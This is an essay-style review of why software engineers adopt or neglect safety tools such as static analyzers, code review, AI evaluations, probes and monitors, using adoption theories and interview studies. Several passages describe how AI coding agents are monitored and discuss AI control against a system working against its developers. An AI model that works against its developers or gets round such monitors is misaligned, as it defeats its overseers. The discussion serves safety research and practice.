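# Why engineers adopt safety tools: peer influence, prestige, identity and workflow friction

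## Safety tools and what counts as adopting one

Safety tools in software engineering are programs or set procedures meant to reveal or prevent harm. Some scan code for security holes. Others test what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or monitor it while it runs. Many are free, yet engineers often don't use them, even when they believe security is important. Researchers have suggested that engineers copy their colleagues, care about their standing, find the tools slow and noisy, doubt that the tools help, or do whatever their managers require.

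The X Window System draws the windows on many Unix and Linux computers. On May 10, 1991, a programmer checked in code that copied a name from a font file into a fixed space in memory without limiting the name's length. A long enough name would overflow the space, and on some systems an ordinary user could exploit the overflow to gain full control of the machine. The flaw remained for more than 22 years, until a scan with cppcheck, a free program that inspects source code for faults, flagged it. The repair, announced on January 7, 2014, in *X.Org Security Advisory* (Coopersmith, 2014), changed one line to limit the name to 99 characters.

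Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) open *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* by asking why the error took so long to catch. Cppcheck dates only from 2009, but they point out that several earlier tools could have caught it, and they conclude that developers apparently did not use them. That is probably right, but it does not establish whether nobody had ever run a scanner on that file or somebody had, years before, and scrolled past the warning. A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for the other.

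### What the tools ask of an engineer

Cppcheck is an example of static analysis, the automatic inspection of code without running it. The engineer waits for the scan, reads the warnings and decides which ones are real. At Facebook, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the team behind an analyzer called Infer aimed for 15 to 20 minutes per proposed change. Waiting is often the smaller part of the cost. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers on security scanners, and more than two-thirds of the papers complained of false alarms. An engineer can spend hours tracking down a fault that turns out not to exist. Some scanners also take hours to set up, and many deliver their results as long files in a format that suits other programs better than people. (A count of papers shows how often researchers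 mention a problem. It does not show how much the problem hurts.)

Code review is a procedure rather than a program. An engineer proposes a change, one or more colleagues comment on it, the author revises it, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. Teams use it to catch faults and also to spread knowledge of the code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, the median respondent reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week. Programmers who write research software seem to do less: 84% of the respondents in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) spent up to five hours. Developers in the company survey also said that AI-assisted coding had increased their reviewing load, because colleagues now submit more and larger changes, sometimes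 without checking them properly first.

The remaining tools are used in AI development. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Somebody has to write the tasks, pay for the computing time, and read enough of the model's answers to know whether the score measures what it appears to measure. Further testing can also deprive engineers outside the testing team of something they like. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon approving of the company's decision to withdraw a "well loved" system for more testing, even though this slowed its own internal progress.

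An interpretability tool analyzes a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer) to explain or detect what the model is doing. A probe is one common kind. To build one, researchers collect prompts that have some property, such as asking for help with a crime, and prompts that lack it. They record the model's internal activity on each prompt and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. This requires access to the model's internals, labeled examples, and someone who can judge whether the probe detects the property itself or an incidental pattern in the examples.

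A monitor watches a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions during use or training. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes one used inside OpenAI. After an AI agent finishes a coding session, another model reviews its actions and reasoning and passes suspicious cases to people. The engineer who ran the session doesn't have to do anything, but someone else has to read the alerts. Ordinary software monitoring gives some idea of how alerts can overwhelm the people who read them. In *Fix Fast* (2021), Facebook engineers wrote that alerts arrived as tasks, that one person could easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and that an important signal could get lost among trivial ones.

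### First use, retention and acting on findings

The word "use" is too broad to describe adoption because it can refer to three different things. First use is the first time an engineer tries a tool. Retention is continued use after that. Acting on findings means changing code, a model or a decision because of what the tool reported.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, show why first use and retention need separate measures. They studied a coding assistant at Microsoft, not a safety tool, but they had usage logs for everyone in the group. They recorded first use when an engineer first opened the assistant, and counted the engineer as retained if they were active on at least five of the 14 days starting that day. Engineers who had used an older version inside their code editor were more likely to try the new one but less likely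 to keep using it.

Their threshold would not suit every safety tool. A team that faithfully runs an evaluation before each release might run it four times a year, and would fail a test of five days in 14. Retention has to mean that people keep using the tool whenever it is needed. Scanners are needed daily, and use of some does decline. Wadhams and colleagues describe a pattern in which a team selects and sets up a tool, finds that it needs constant attention, and gradually uses it less until it no longer serves any purpose.

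It is hard to measure whether developers act on a tool's findings. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) classes a warning as non-actionable whenever developers leave it unaddressed, though it acknowledges that some of them may never have seen the warning. An unaddressed warning is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered it and decided against a fix. Similarly, Facebook's engineers count a report as acted on when the author of a code change edits it so that the report goes away, even though the edit may not make the code any safer.

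The clearest example of a tool that ran on all of an app's code but changed almost nothing is Infer's first deployment, also at Facebook. Infer scanned the company's entire Android app every night, and the team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Although the team had worked to get false alarms below what it thought was 20%, the developers fixed almost none of the issues. The team then moved the same analysis into code review, where Infer posted its warnings as comments on changes that engineers had just submitted, and the fix rate rose above 70%.

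Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the difference. A warning during review concerns code that the engineer already has in mind, and it usually reaches the person who wrote the fault. Both reasons concern friction and relevance, and they are plausible. But the move also put warnings that had gone privately to one developer in a place where colleagues were reading and commenting. The team did not test whether that mattered, so it is unclear how much of the jump from near zero to 70% was social.

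Choosing a tool is also different from merely working where it runs. A mandate is a requirement by managers, a platform or the law. A default is a tool that runs unless someone turns it off. Mandates can require opposite things. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, require human review of every change, while the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code. We can therefore learn very little about what programmers in either place think of code review from whether they do it.

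Surveys can blur the difference between choosing a tool and having it run by default. Witschey and colleagues counted respondents among the most frequent users if they usually ran security tools, or if such tools automatically analyzed their code at check-in or build. A developer who had never knowingly opened a scanner could truthfully choose that answer. When a tool runs by default, first use and retention mostly happen without any decision by the developer, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone acts on the findings.

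### Benefits that nobody sees

Safety tools mostly help by preventing harm, which users find harder to notice than the benefits of most new tools, such as faster work. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, describes preventive innovations as ones that people adopt now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and argues that they spread slowly, in part because the reward comes late. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives household examples, including burglar alarms and flood insurance. A homeowner who installs an alarm and is never burgled cannot tell whether the alarm prevented a burglary.

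Security tools fit this description, as Witschey and colleagues argue, though not perfectly. A scanner's user does see warnings, and sometimes a real fault, but not the break-in that the fault would have allowed. If someone had capped that font name at 99 characters in 1991, the next two decades would have looked much the same to them, because the flaw went unnoticed for that long anyway.

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied why most company efforts to use new improvement methods fail, and concluded that the failures have little to do with the particular method. The remark behind the title also appears in The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*, which says that companies reward the people who put out fires over the people who prevent them. If a workplace gives credit this way, the desire for prestige could easily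 draw engineers away from safety tools.

Some evidence suggests that a preventive purpose can encourage adoption. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, surveyed 284 people in Finland about renting a solar panel or buying solar electricity. They found that the preventive side of solar power, its contribution to limiting climate change, raised people's intention to sign up more than any other factor they measured, although they had expected it to lower that intention. The study measured intentions rather than purchases, the respondents had come to an electricity company's website of their own accord, and the monthly sums were only a few euros. People may like the idea of prevention and still not do the recurring work that a scanner requires.

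### Four explanations

The first candidate is social motives, which are reasons for acting that depend on other people. They come in several forms. Peer exposure is the share of an engineer's colleagues who already use a tool, or how much the engineer sees them use it. Prestige is the standing an engineer gains among colleagues or in the wider profession by using or building a tool. Professional identity is an engineer's view of what kind of engineer they are and what work belongs to them. Someone who thinks of security as the security team's job may ignore a scanner without feeling negligent. Felt accountability is the sense of having to answer to others for the result, including the embarrassment of shipping something unsafe. Newman and colleagues cite research by Alami and colleagues, who found that AI review tools erode the shared accountability of peer review, partly because review by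 a machine is not reciprocal.

Workflow friction covers the time, interruptions, false alarms, computing load and setup that a tool imposes. Developers appear to weigh it heavily. Developers at Microsoft surveyed by Christakis and Bird were willing to let a tool miss some real faults in exchange for far fewer false alarms, according to the summary in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026).

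Perceived usefulness is the engineer's belief that the tool finds real problems or makes the job easier. This differs from friction, because how pleasant a tool is to use doesn't determine whether it is worth using. Mandates are the remaining explanation, and the least psychological. Engineers use the tool because someone with authority requires it or because it is on by default.

These explanations overlap. False alarms waste time and also convince people that a tool is useless. Watching a colleague catch a serious fault may exert social pressure, but it also provides good evidence that the tool works. Vassallo and colleagues found that developers engaged much more with scanner results on projects that had a dedicated security engineer or a "security champion" on the team, a finding that *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* also reports. This fits all four explanations, because such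 a person might lend the tool prestige, but might equally well sort out the false alarms, explain the warnings, or pass on orders from above.

### Reading an odds ratio

Much of the evidence on these explanations comes as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied when a predictor rises by one step, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree" on a survey. Readers often mistake it for a ratio of probabilities.

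Witschey and colleagues obtained an odds ratio of 3.16 for the statement that users of security tools have more prestige, so the odds of using a tool are 3.16 times as high with each step of agreement. If 20% of engineers at one level of agreement use a tool, their odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. One step higher, the odds are 0.25 × 3.16 = 0.79. Probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so about 44% of engineers at that level use a tool (0.79 / 1.79). That is a large difference, but well short of 3.16 times as many users. Two steps higher, the figure is about 71%.

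The change in probability depends heavily on the baseline. The same odds ratio raises a baseline of 1% to about 3.1%, roughly tripling it, but raises a baseline of 80% only to about 93%. Some authors report an odds ratio as a percentage change in the odds, so when Murphy-Hill and colleagues report odds 216% higher, they mean an odds ratio of 3.16.

These calculations don't show which way the influence runs. Engineers might adopt a tool because its users have prestige, but engineers who already use it might also think well of people like themselves. Peer exposure is similarly hard to interpret because of homophily, the tendency of similar people to cluster together. An engineer and a colleague may both run a scanner because they care about security, without either having influenced the other.

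## Theories of why engineers take up a tool

Researchers who study how engineers adopt tools mostly borrow from two older theories. Diffusion of innovations, which grew out of studies of farmers, explains how a new practice spreads through a community. The technology acceptance model, which comes from research on office software, explains why one person decides to use a system. A threshold model works better for calculating how one engineer's choice affects the next one's, because neither theory provides a way to do that.

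### Diffusion of innovations

A study of 259 farmers in two Iowa communities found that all but two adopted hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941. The seed gave very good results, yet the average farmer took about nine years to adopt it after first hearing of it, and farmers usually started with about an acre. They typically heard of the seed from a salesman, but most often credited their neighbors with persuading them. Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, calls the study the most influential in diffusion research.

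Rogers argues that some innovations spread faster than others because of how people perceive five attributes, including relative advantage, complexity and trialability. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. A scanner often replaces nothing, so engineers compare it with not scanning, which takes no effort and produces no false alarms. Complexity is how hard the innovation is to understand and use, and trialability is whether people can try it on a small scale first. An engineer can run cppcheck on one file and stop using it if the results are poor. A probe takes far more preparation, and no single engineer can try out a monitor that covers every AI agent in a company. The theory therefore predicts that scanners will spread through individual choice more easily than probes, and that monitors will spread mostly because management requires them.

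Observability is how easily other people can see an innovation's results. Engineers can see that a colleague uses a safety tool without seeing that it helps. When Infer posted its warnings in code review, everyone on the review could see the tool at work, but nobody could see the crash that a fix had prevented. *Information Technology Adoption Across Time* (Karahanna, Straub and Chervany, 1999) lists the two separately, as visibility and result demonstrability. A company can raise visibility by moving a tool into a shared space. It can demonstrate results by, for example, reporting a real fault that the tool caught before release.

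The remaining attribute, compatibility, is how well an innovation fits people's values, experience and needs. Rogers illustrates it with a preventive innovation, boiling drinking water. A health worker spent two years urging housewives in Los Molinas, a Peruvian village of 200 families, to boil their water, and persuaded eleven. The villagers associated boiled water with illness, so a healthy person who drank it was breaking with custom. One woman who started boiling her water was an outsider with no standing in the village to lose, and Rogers thinks she wanted the approval of the higher-status health worker. Professional identity could similarly make an engineer who uses a scanner seem slightly odd to the rest of the team, however good the scanner is.

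The theory makes it hard to compare explanations, because Rogers counts prestige and convenience, alongside economic gain, as parts of relative advantage. If a study finds that relative advantage predicts adoption, we still don't know whether engineers wanted status, saved time or found more bugs. Only three of the theory's attributes (relative advantage, compatibility and complexity) were consistently related to adoption or use in a 1982 meta-analysis by Tornatzky and Klein, cited by Karahanna and colleagues. Observability, the attribute most closely tied to watching one's peers, was not consistently related to either.

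Rogers also distinguishes individuals' own choices from decisions an authority makes for them. Authority decisions generally bring the fastest adoption, but people may get around them. In 1974, US law began requiring new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the driver and front-seat passenger had fastened their seat belts. The public hated it, and Congress reversed the law after about a year. Engineers may react similarly to a rule that blocks every code change until its author has cleared the scanner's warnings, and unlike most drivers, they usually know how to switch a warning off.

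### The technology acceptance model

In the much simpler technology acceptance model, people use a system if they intend to, and they intend to if they think it is useful for the task and easy to use (Marikyan and Papagiannidis 2023, *Technology Acceptance Model*). The model dates from Davis (1989), *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, which found that perceived usefulness correlated with use more strongly than perceived ease of use did. Ease of use still had correlations of 0.45 with current use and 0.59 with future use. Davis's regressions suggested that it may work mainly by making a system seem more useful. For example, an engineer might give up on a scanner during setup and never see it find anything. Reducing friction could then make a tool seem more useful even if it catches no more faults.

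*Explaining Developer Attitude Toward Using Formalized Commercial Methodologies* defines usefulness as the degree to which a method enhances the developer's own job performance. A scanner may protect a million customers without improving the performance of the engineer who runs it, and may even harm that performance if managers reward speed. The model therefore predicts low uptake of safety tools unless safety counts as part of the job or the tool also saves its user time. It could also explain why engineers who believe in security leave free scanners unused, since they can think security matters without thinking a scanner will help them do their work.

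*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) found that social pressure had no effect on people's intentions to use a system, which seems to count against theories based on peer influence. After 14 weeks, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in those intentions. Ease of use had a small effect that faded.

But Karahanna and colleagues point out that most such studies questioned people who were already using the technology. They surveyed both users and potential adopters of Microsoft Windows in one organization. Only perceived social pressure predicted whether potential adopters intended to start using Windows, while only users' own attitude toward it predicted whether they intended to continue. If safety tools work the same way, colleagues can get an engineer to try a scanner, but whether the engineer keeps using it will depend on their own opinion of it.

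The survey measured intentions rather than behavior. It also compared different people instead of following the same people over time, so its users were those who had liked Windows enough to keep using it. Social motives still mattered after adoption, as users' attitudes depended partly on whether they thought Windows improved their image.

Studies of development methodologies (set procedures for building software) come closer to safety tools. In *Investigating determinants of software developers' intentions to follow methodologies* (2003), a mandate raised developers' intentions to follow a methodology, but usefulness, compatibility and social pressure had stronger direct effects. Huisman found in *Factors that affect the use and acceptance of systems development methodologies* that support from managers and fellow developers mattered, as did relative advantage, compatibility and being able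 to try a methodology before adopting it.

### A threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person, who then acts too. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the crowd would be almost identical, but nobody would join the first person and the riot would end with one broken window.

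The same reasoning applies to a scanner. Suppose an engineer adopts it when

b − f + s × n ≥ 0

where b is the scanner's benefit to that engineer, f is the friction, n is the number of peers who already use it, and s is how much each of those peers adds to its appeal. Measure everything in minutes a day. Ten engineers have benefits of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and s is 1 minute.

With 10 minutes of friction, the keenest engineer, who gets 10 minutes of benefit, breaks even and adopts. The next gets 9 minutes of benefit plus 1 for the peer who has adopted, also 10 in total, and adopts too. This continues down to the least keen engineer, who gets 1 minute of benefit plus 9 for the nine peers who have adopted. With 11 minutes of friction, the keenest engineer falls a minute short and doesn't adopt. The others don't either, because they get less benefit and have no peer to follow.

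A manager could respond by ordering one engineer to use the scanner. The result depends on which one.

| Friction | Engineer under orders | Total using the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | none | 10 |
| 11 minutes | none | 0 |
| 11 minutes | the keenest (benefit 10) | 1 |
| 11 minutes | a middling one (benefit 5) | 6 |
| 11 minutes | the least keen (benefit 1) | 10 |

If the manager orders only the keenest engineer to use the tool, no one else follows, because the next keenest has 9 minutes of benefit and one peer using it, which together fall short of the 11 minutes needed. If the manager instead orders the least keen engineer to use it, the keenest gains the one peer they lacked, and the rest follow in turn. But the least keen engineer is a minute short even with nine peers using the tool, so if the manager withdraws the order, that engineer stops, then the next least keen, and eventually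 everyone.

This result depends on the benefits being spaced exactly as far apart as the value of one peer, so it is not a reason for managers to always start with the reluctant. If s were 2 minutes, ordering any one of the ten to use the tool would lead everyone to adopt it, and they would all keep using it after the order ended.

A more robust lesson is that a small change in friction can determine whether peer influence has any effect. At 10 minutes of friction, nine of the ten engineers adopt only because of their peers. At 11 minutes, no one adopts, and increasing s doesn't help because it multiplies the influence of existing adopters, which is zero. A study would therefore find a very large peer effect in the first team and none in the second.

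The model assumes that engineers can see who uses the scanner, but many run such tools privately. Granovetter notes that if adopters keep quiet, other people's thresholds may already have been passed without their knowing it. The model also gives every peer equal weight. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* finds that when people need confirmation from several sources, as they may with unproven technologies, wide connections between groups matter as well as long ones. Several users on a neighboring team might therefore persuade an engineer more effectively than one enthusiast in a distant office.

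Real engineers also don't decide by exact calculation. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) found that when simulated people acted slightly at random, cascades could start that would otherwise never have begun. In the stalled team of ten, if any engineer other than the keenest tried the scanner out of curiosity and kept using it, at least one colleague would follow.

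The term s combines social pressure, practical help and evidence that the scanner works. The benefit may also shrink as others adopt, since a tenth person scanning the same shared code will probably find little. The model also covers only whether engineers use the scanner, and all ten could use it while ignoring every warning.

### Why data on peers mislead

Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When it starts to rain, people on a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time, but they are mostly responding to the rain rather than to one another. Engineers on one team also work under many of the same conditions, so they may take up a tool at about the same time without influencing one another much.

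Homophily alone can make it look as if teammates influence each other's choice of tools. Suppose the members of one team care about security and the members of another don't. Each member of the first team has an 80% chance of using a scanner, each member of the second has a 20% chance, and nobody influences anybody. If we pick a user at random, a given teammate has a 68% chance of also using a scanner, compared with 32% if we pick a non-user. That is an odds ratio of about 4.5.

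A shared manager could produce the same numbers by recommending the scanner to one team and not the other. Rogers's evidence has this problem. He compares two similar Korean women, one from a village where 57% of eligible couples used family planning and one from a village where 26% did. He predicts that the first is more likely to adopt it because her friends and neighbors have, but he adds that her village's leaders were especially committed to family planning. He also takes clusters of solar water heaters on Californian city blocks as evidence of peer networks, but neighbors may have similar roofs, similar incomes and the same salesman.

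Mutual influence causes a different problem. If two engineers who sit together influence each other, their behavior will match, but the match doesn't show whose behavior changed first. An analyst who treats one engineer's use as the cause of the other's will also count influence in the opposite direction, and so overstate the effect.

Granovetter calculates that if random crowds of 100 form in a city with evenly spread thresholds, just over half will end with either no rioters or one, while others may turn into large riots. Two teams in the same company could likewise differ widely by chance in how many engineers adopt a tool, without any meaningful difference in management or attitudes.

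The cleanest way to separate these explanations is to randomize what peers do. Researchers could give randomly chosen engineers a scanner and help with setting it up, then measure adoption among colleagues who received nothing. Because chance decides who has a colleague with the scanner, similar tastes and shared managers can't explain a difference in adoption. The experiment would need many teams, since the effect may depend heavily on which engineers are chosen. Researchers could instead tell a random half of the engineers how many of their colleagues use the tool, which isolates the effect of knowing how many peers use it.

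Without an experiment, usage logs, such as those from Microsoft, can help identify peer influence by showing whether engineers adopted a tool after their colleagues did. But the same order could arise if a manager announced the tool and the keen engineers took it up first. Researchers can test for this by looking at colleagues who have the same manager but whose work the engineer never sees. If their adoption predicts the engineer's as well as that of colleagues whose work the engineer sees, the cause is probably the manager.

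Comparing developers on the same team holds much of their context constant. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company about AI coding tools. The members of each pair had the same manager, role, seniority and main programming language, but the median frequent user had used GitHub Copilot on 33 days in an eight-week period, and the median infrequent user on 5.5. Frequent users tended to persist when the tool failed, while infrequent users more often gave up quickly. Differences between managers can't explain this contrast, but the study didn't measure peer influence, and persistence might be a result of frequent use as much as a cause of it.

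### When companies choose for an audience

Companies also choose safety tools, often before their engineers get to choose. In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, considers how AI developers decide which safety measures to take. In the simplest version of the model, a developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. People who want more safety can either invent measures that work better and sacrifice less usefulness, or persuade the developer to accept a larger sacrifice.

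Shlegeris thinks this describes two situations well. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks, but well-informed employees have bargaining power, for instance because they could quit. The company agrees to changes up to some total burden, and the employees pick the ones they think will improve safety the most.

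The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm poorly informed staff will choose whatever calms them most cheaply. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on claims they can justify to their own audience, so the company will too. Legislators have to specify measures in advance and prefer ones that outsiders can verify. Shlegeris suggests these cases are plausibly more important than the simple bargain. Cost still matters, but so do how easily outsiders can understand a demand, who likes it, and whether anyone can check that the company has complied.

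Suppose a company can afford one of two measures, each costing 20 engineer-days. A probe would prevent five harmful incidents a year, but only people with access to the model's internals could confirm this. A published evaluation would prevent one, and anyone could read the results. A company seeking the most safety per unit of cost picks the probe. A company trying to satisfy a regulator picks the evaluation, and would still pick it if researchers doubled the number of incidents that the probe prevents. Legibility then matters more than effectiveness, because the audience can't reward an improvement it can't see. (The staff are an audience too, and interpretability appeals to many researchers for its own sake, which might tip the choice back toward the probe.)

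This theory predicts that a company under outside pressure will work on increasing the share of AI agent sessions it monitors before it works on increasing the share of dangerous sessions the monitor catches, because it can publish the first figure and the second is much harder for outsiders to check. A company making efficient tradeoffs would put its effort wherever another day of work reduced risk the most.

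Friction still matters in this account. Shlegeris considers it reasonably likely that a few people inside AI companies, implementing techniques that need few resources, will be an important source of risk reduction, and convenience is crucial for them. Legibility and effectiveness also don't always conflict. Shlegeris favors AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from an AI system that is working against its developers, partly on the grounds that outsiders can evaluate it more robustly than attempts to give the system good aims.

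## Interviews and workplace studies of security and code review

A programmer changed a large amount of his team's shared code, and the system emailed his colleagues about it. One of them asked why he had changed so much. He explained that FindBugs, a free static analysis tool, had recommended the changes, and showed the colleague one of its reports. The colleague downloaded FindBugs and started using it.

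For *Peer Interaction Effectively, yet Infrequently, Enables Programmers to Discover New Tools*, Murphy-Hill and Murphy (2010) interviewed 18 programmers about how they had found their tools. They heard about a colleague who noticed something odd, asked about it, saw FindBugs results from code he had a reason to care about, and tried the tool. Interviews are good at revealing this kind of mechanism, whereas a usage log would record only that two people on one team had started using FindBugs.

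### Learning tools from colleagues

Murphy-Hill and Murphy first asked each programmer to pick three tools from a list and recall how they had found them. They then asked which two ways of finding tools were most likely to lead the programmer to use a tool again. They waited until after these questions to reveal that they were particularly interested in colleagues.

| How programmers found tools | Discoveries they recalled | Programmers who rated it among the most effective |
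|---|---|---|
| Stumbling on the tool in a program | 10 | 3 |
| Tutorial | 8 | 3 |
| Watching a colleague | 7 | 12 |
| Discussion thread | 4 | 3 |
| Twitter or a news feed | 3 | 5 |
| Written description | 3 | 1 |
| Colleague's recommendation | 1 | 9 |

Fifteen of the 18 programmers rated watching a colleague or getting a colleague's recommendation among the most effective ways to discover tools, but only 8 of the 36 discoveries came from colleagues. Seven programmers, including the four most experienced, said they learned a tool from a colleague between once a year and once every three months.

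Both findings can be true because effectiveness is how likely a programmer is to keep using a tool after seeing a colleague use it, and frequency is how often that happens. For example, a programmer might find 20 tools by chance in a year and keep using 2 of them, and see colleagues use 2 unfamiliar tools and keep using 1. The programmer is five times as likely to keep using a tool seen with a colleague (50% compared with 10%), but only one of the three tools kept came from a colleague.

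The true share of tools that programmers first learned about from colleagues may be even lower than 8 in 36. People probably remember the tools they kept better than those they dropped, which would inflate the share if they are more likely to keep tools they learned about from colleagues. But the list showed tools from programming environments, many of which a user can find by exploring the menus. Hardly anyone finds a separate security scanner that way, so colleagues may matter more for safety tools than these counts suggest.

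The programmers most often credited trust when a way of finding tools worked. They took a tool seriously if someone they respected had done well with it. They also liked seeing it solve a real problem, which suggests that colleagues influence each other partly by showing that a tool works. Two interviewees who sometimes edited code together remotely had saved their messages. In one exchange, one saw text move on the screen, asked what the other had done, and got an explanation of the command within a minute.

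Such exchanges are rare partly because many tools are hard to notice. A keyboard shortcut doesn't appear on the screen, and a scanner that finds nothing may leave no trace in the code. Colleagues who have worked together for years already know each other's tools, and people facing a deadline don't want a demonstration. One programmer felt uncomfortable charging clients for time spent learning a tool. Programmers were more hesitant to recommend a tool than to ask about one. One said he usually watched for a while before suggesting anything, because the other person might be comfortable with their own way of working.

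Seniority seemed to matter little. Most exchanges were between programmers of similar experience, and two interviewees thought that junior programmers did more of the teaching because they had more time to explore. But the 18 interviewees may well have been keener than most programmers to learn from other people, since most came from a list of volunteers at an open-source conference and all had agreed to spend an hour talking about how they discover tools.

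### Prominent developers and company policy

Witschey and colleagues based their survey of security tools on earlier interviews with 42 professional developers. Developers at some companies thought it was "cool" to use new security tools, while policy at others had encouraged a culture of using only approved ones. Interviewees trusted prominent developers they knew of online more than their managers, and some trusted these developers as much as their colleagues.

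When developers haven't worked with someone, they may judge that person's advice by their online reputation instead. But a prominent developer can't show how a scanner performs on someone else's code. The programmers whom Murphy-Hill and Murphy interviewed were divided about Twitter for similar reasons. Five rated Twitter or news feeds among the best ways to find tools, while another complained that people on Twitter recommended the latest tools rather than the most useful ones.

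If a tool is cool partly because it's new, this kind of prestige will probably do more to get developers to try it than to keep them using it, and a scanner has to keep running long after the novelty has worn off. A culture that allows only approved tools has roughly the opposite problem, because it can keep an established scanner in use but gives developers little chance to try a better one.

Every interviewee whose company required security tools said they used them. Witschey and colleagues contrast this with hospitals, where workers often get around rules requiring them to scan patient and drug barcodes. They suggest that developers comply because they find the tools help them do their work. That may be right, but few people will volunteer to an interviewer that they ignore company rules.

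The interviews also provide some evidence about professional identity. Developers who interacted with security experts felt more personally responsible for security, and those who often interacted with security teams were more likely to use the tools. Contact with experts may change what developers consider their job, or developers who already cared about security may have sought the experts out. Some developers saw no need for the tools because only trusted users could log in to their software.

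### What developers dislike about scanners

Friction was the main theme of another interview study, *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, 16 of them professionals at one large company. They asked the developers about their experience with static analysis tools, watched most of them use one, and invited them to design something better. All 20 thought static analysis was beneficial, but 14 complained about the output, including false alarms and long, unstructured lists of warnings, and 15 complained about how the tools fitted into their work.

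The most common complaint, which 19 developers made, was that the results were hard to understand. One developer got a warning about a particular way of signaling an error. He wanted to know why it was bad and what to do instead, but the tool's explanations didn't help. FindBugs also displayed its full list of warnings in a separate view from the code. Another developer said that having to open that view guaranteed that unmotivated people wouldn't bother.

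Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional developer, Susie, whose story they based on one interviewee's experience. Susie installs FindBugs and is very happy with it at first, but she gets tired of hunting for the warnings and struggling to interpret them. She goes back to inspecting her code by hand because she prefers the extra work to the confusion. She still cares about faults in her code, so a campaign to persuade her that quality matters would not help.

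Later research has found much the same problems. In the review by Wadhams and colleagues, false alarms came up in nearly twice as many papers as poor output, the next most common complaint. The complaints have some basis in how the tools perform. A master's thesis by Wadhams (2024), *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing*, describes a study in which Nachtigall and colleagues set up and ran 46 tools. More than half of the tools gave too little detail in their warnings, and more than three-quarters gave poor suggestions for fixes.

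Wadhams then tried to reduce the friction for one development team. A new system ran a scanner every night, or whenever a developer asked to merge a change, and turned the warnings into readable entries in the software the team already used to track its work. Developers said this made them more willing to use the scanner, but that does not show that they fixed more faults. Part of the effect may also have been social, as it may have been when Facebook moved Infer's warnings into code review.

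### Why interviews can't rank the reasons

The 19 developers who complained to Johnson and colleagues about confusing results included regular users of the tools, including one for whom static analysis was an integral part of the job. If users and non-users both find the results confusing, confusion alone can't explain why only some of them use the tools. The study therefore doesn't show that confusing results are the main reason developers don't use scanners. It also missed developers who had never heard of such tools, because everyone interviewed had used one at some point.

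The answers also depend on the questions, and the researchers in each study learned most about what they asked. Johnson and colleagues asked what makes a good static analysis tool, and sorted the replies under headings such as output, customizability and workflow. The only heading about other people was teamwork, which covered problems like sharing a tool's settings. The researchers who ran the 42 interviews on security tools set out to study social influences and found many. Emerson Murphy-Hill worked on both projects, so rival researchers with incompatible views don't explain the difference.

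Witschey and colleagues say that a manager couldn't tell from their interviews whether to promote a more usable tool or set company standards for security, so they followed up with a survey. Adding more interviews doesn't solve this problem. In *DASP*, Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 practitioners from 25 companies and identified 33 things that could drive developers to adopt security practices, including three they hadn't found in earlier research. A manager can use this list to check for neglected causes, but not to decide which to address first.

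People interviewed about past decisions may also forget how their colleagues influenced them. Some programmers in Murphy-Hill and Murphy's study had trouble remembering when they had learned tools from colleagues. Someone who gave up on a scanner three years ago may vividly remember the false alarms but forget that nobody else on the team was using it.

People also like to look good in interviews. Engineers sound discerning if they say a scanner is too noisy, but weak if they admit they were afraid of looking odd in front of the team. I therefore expect them to understate conformity and embarrassment, and to overstate friction.

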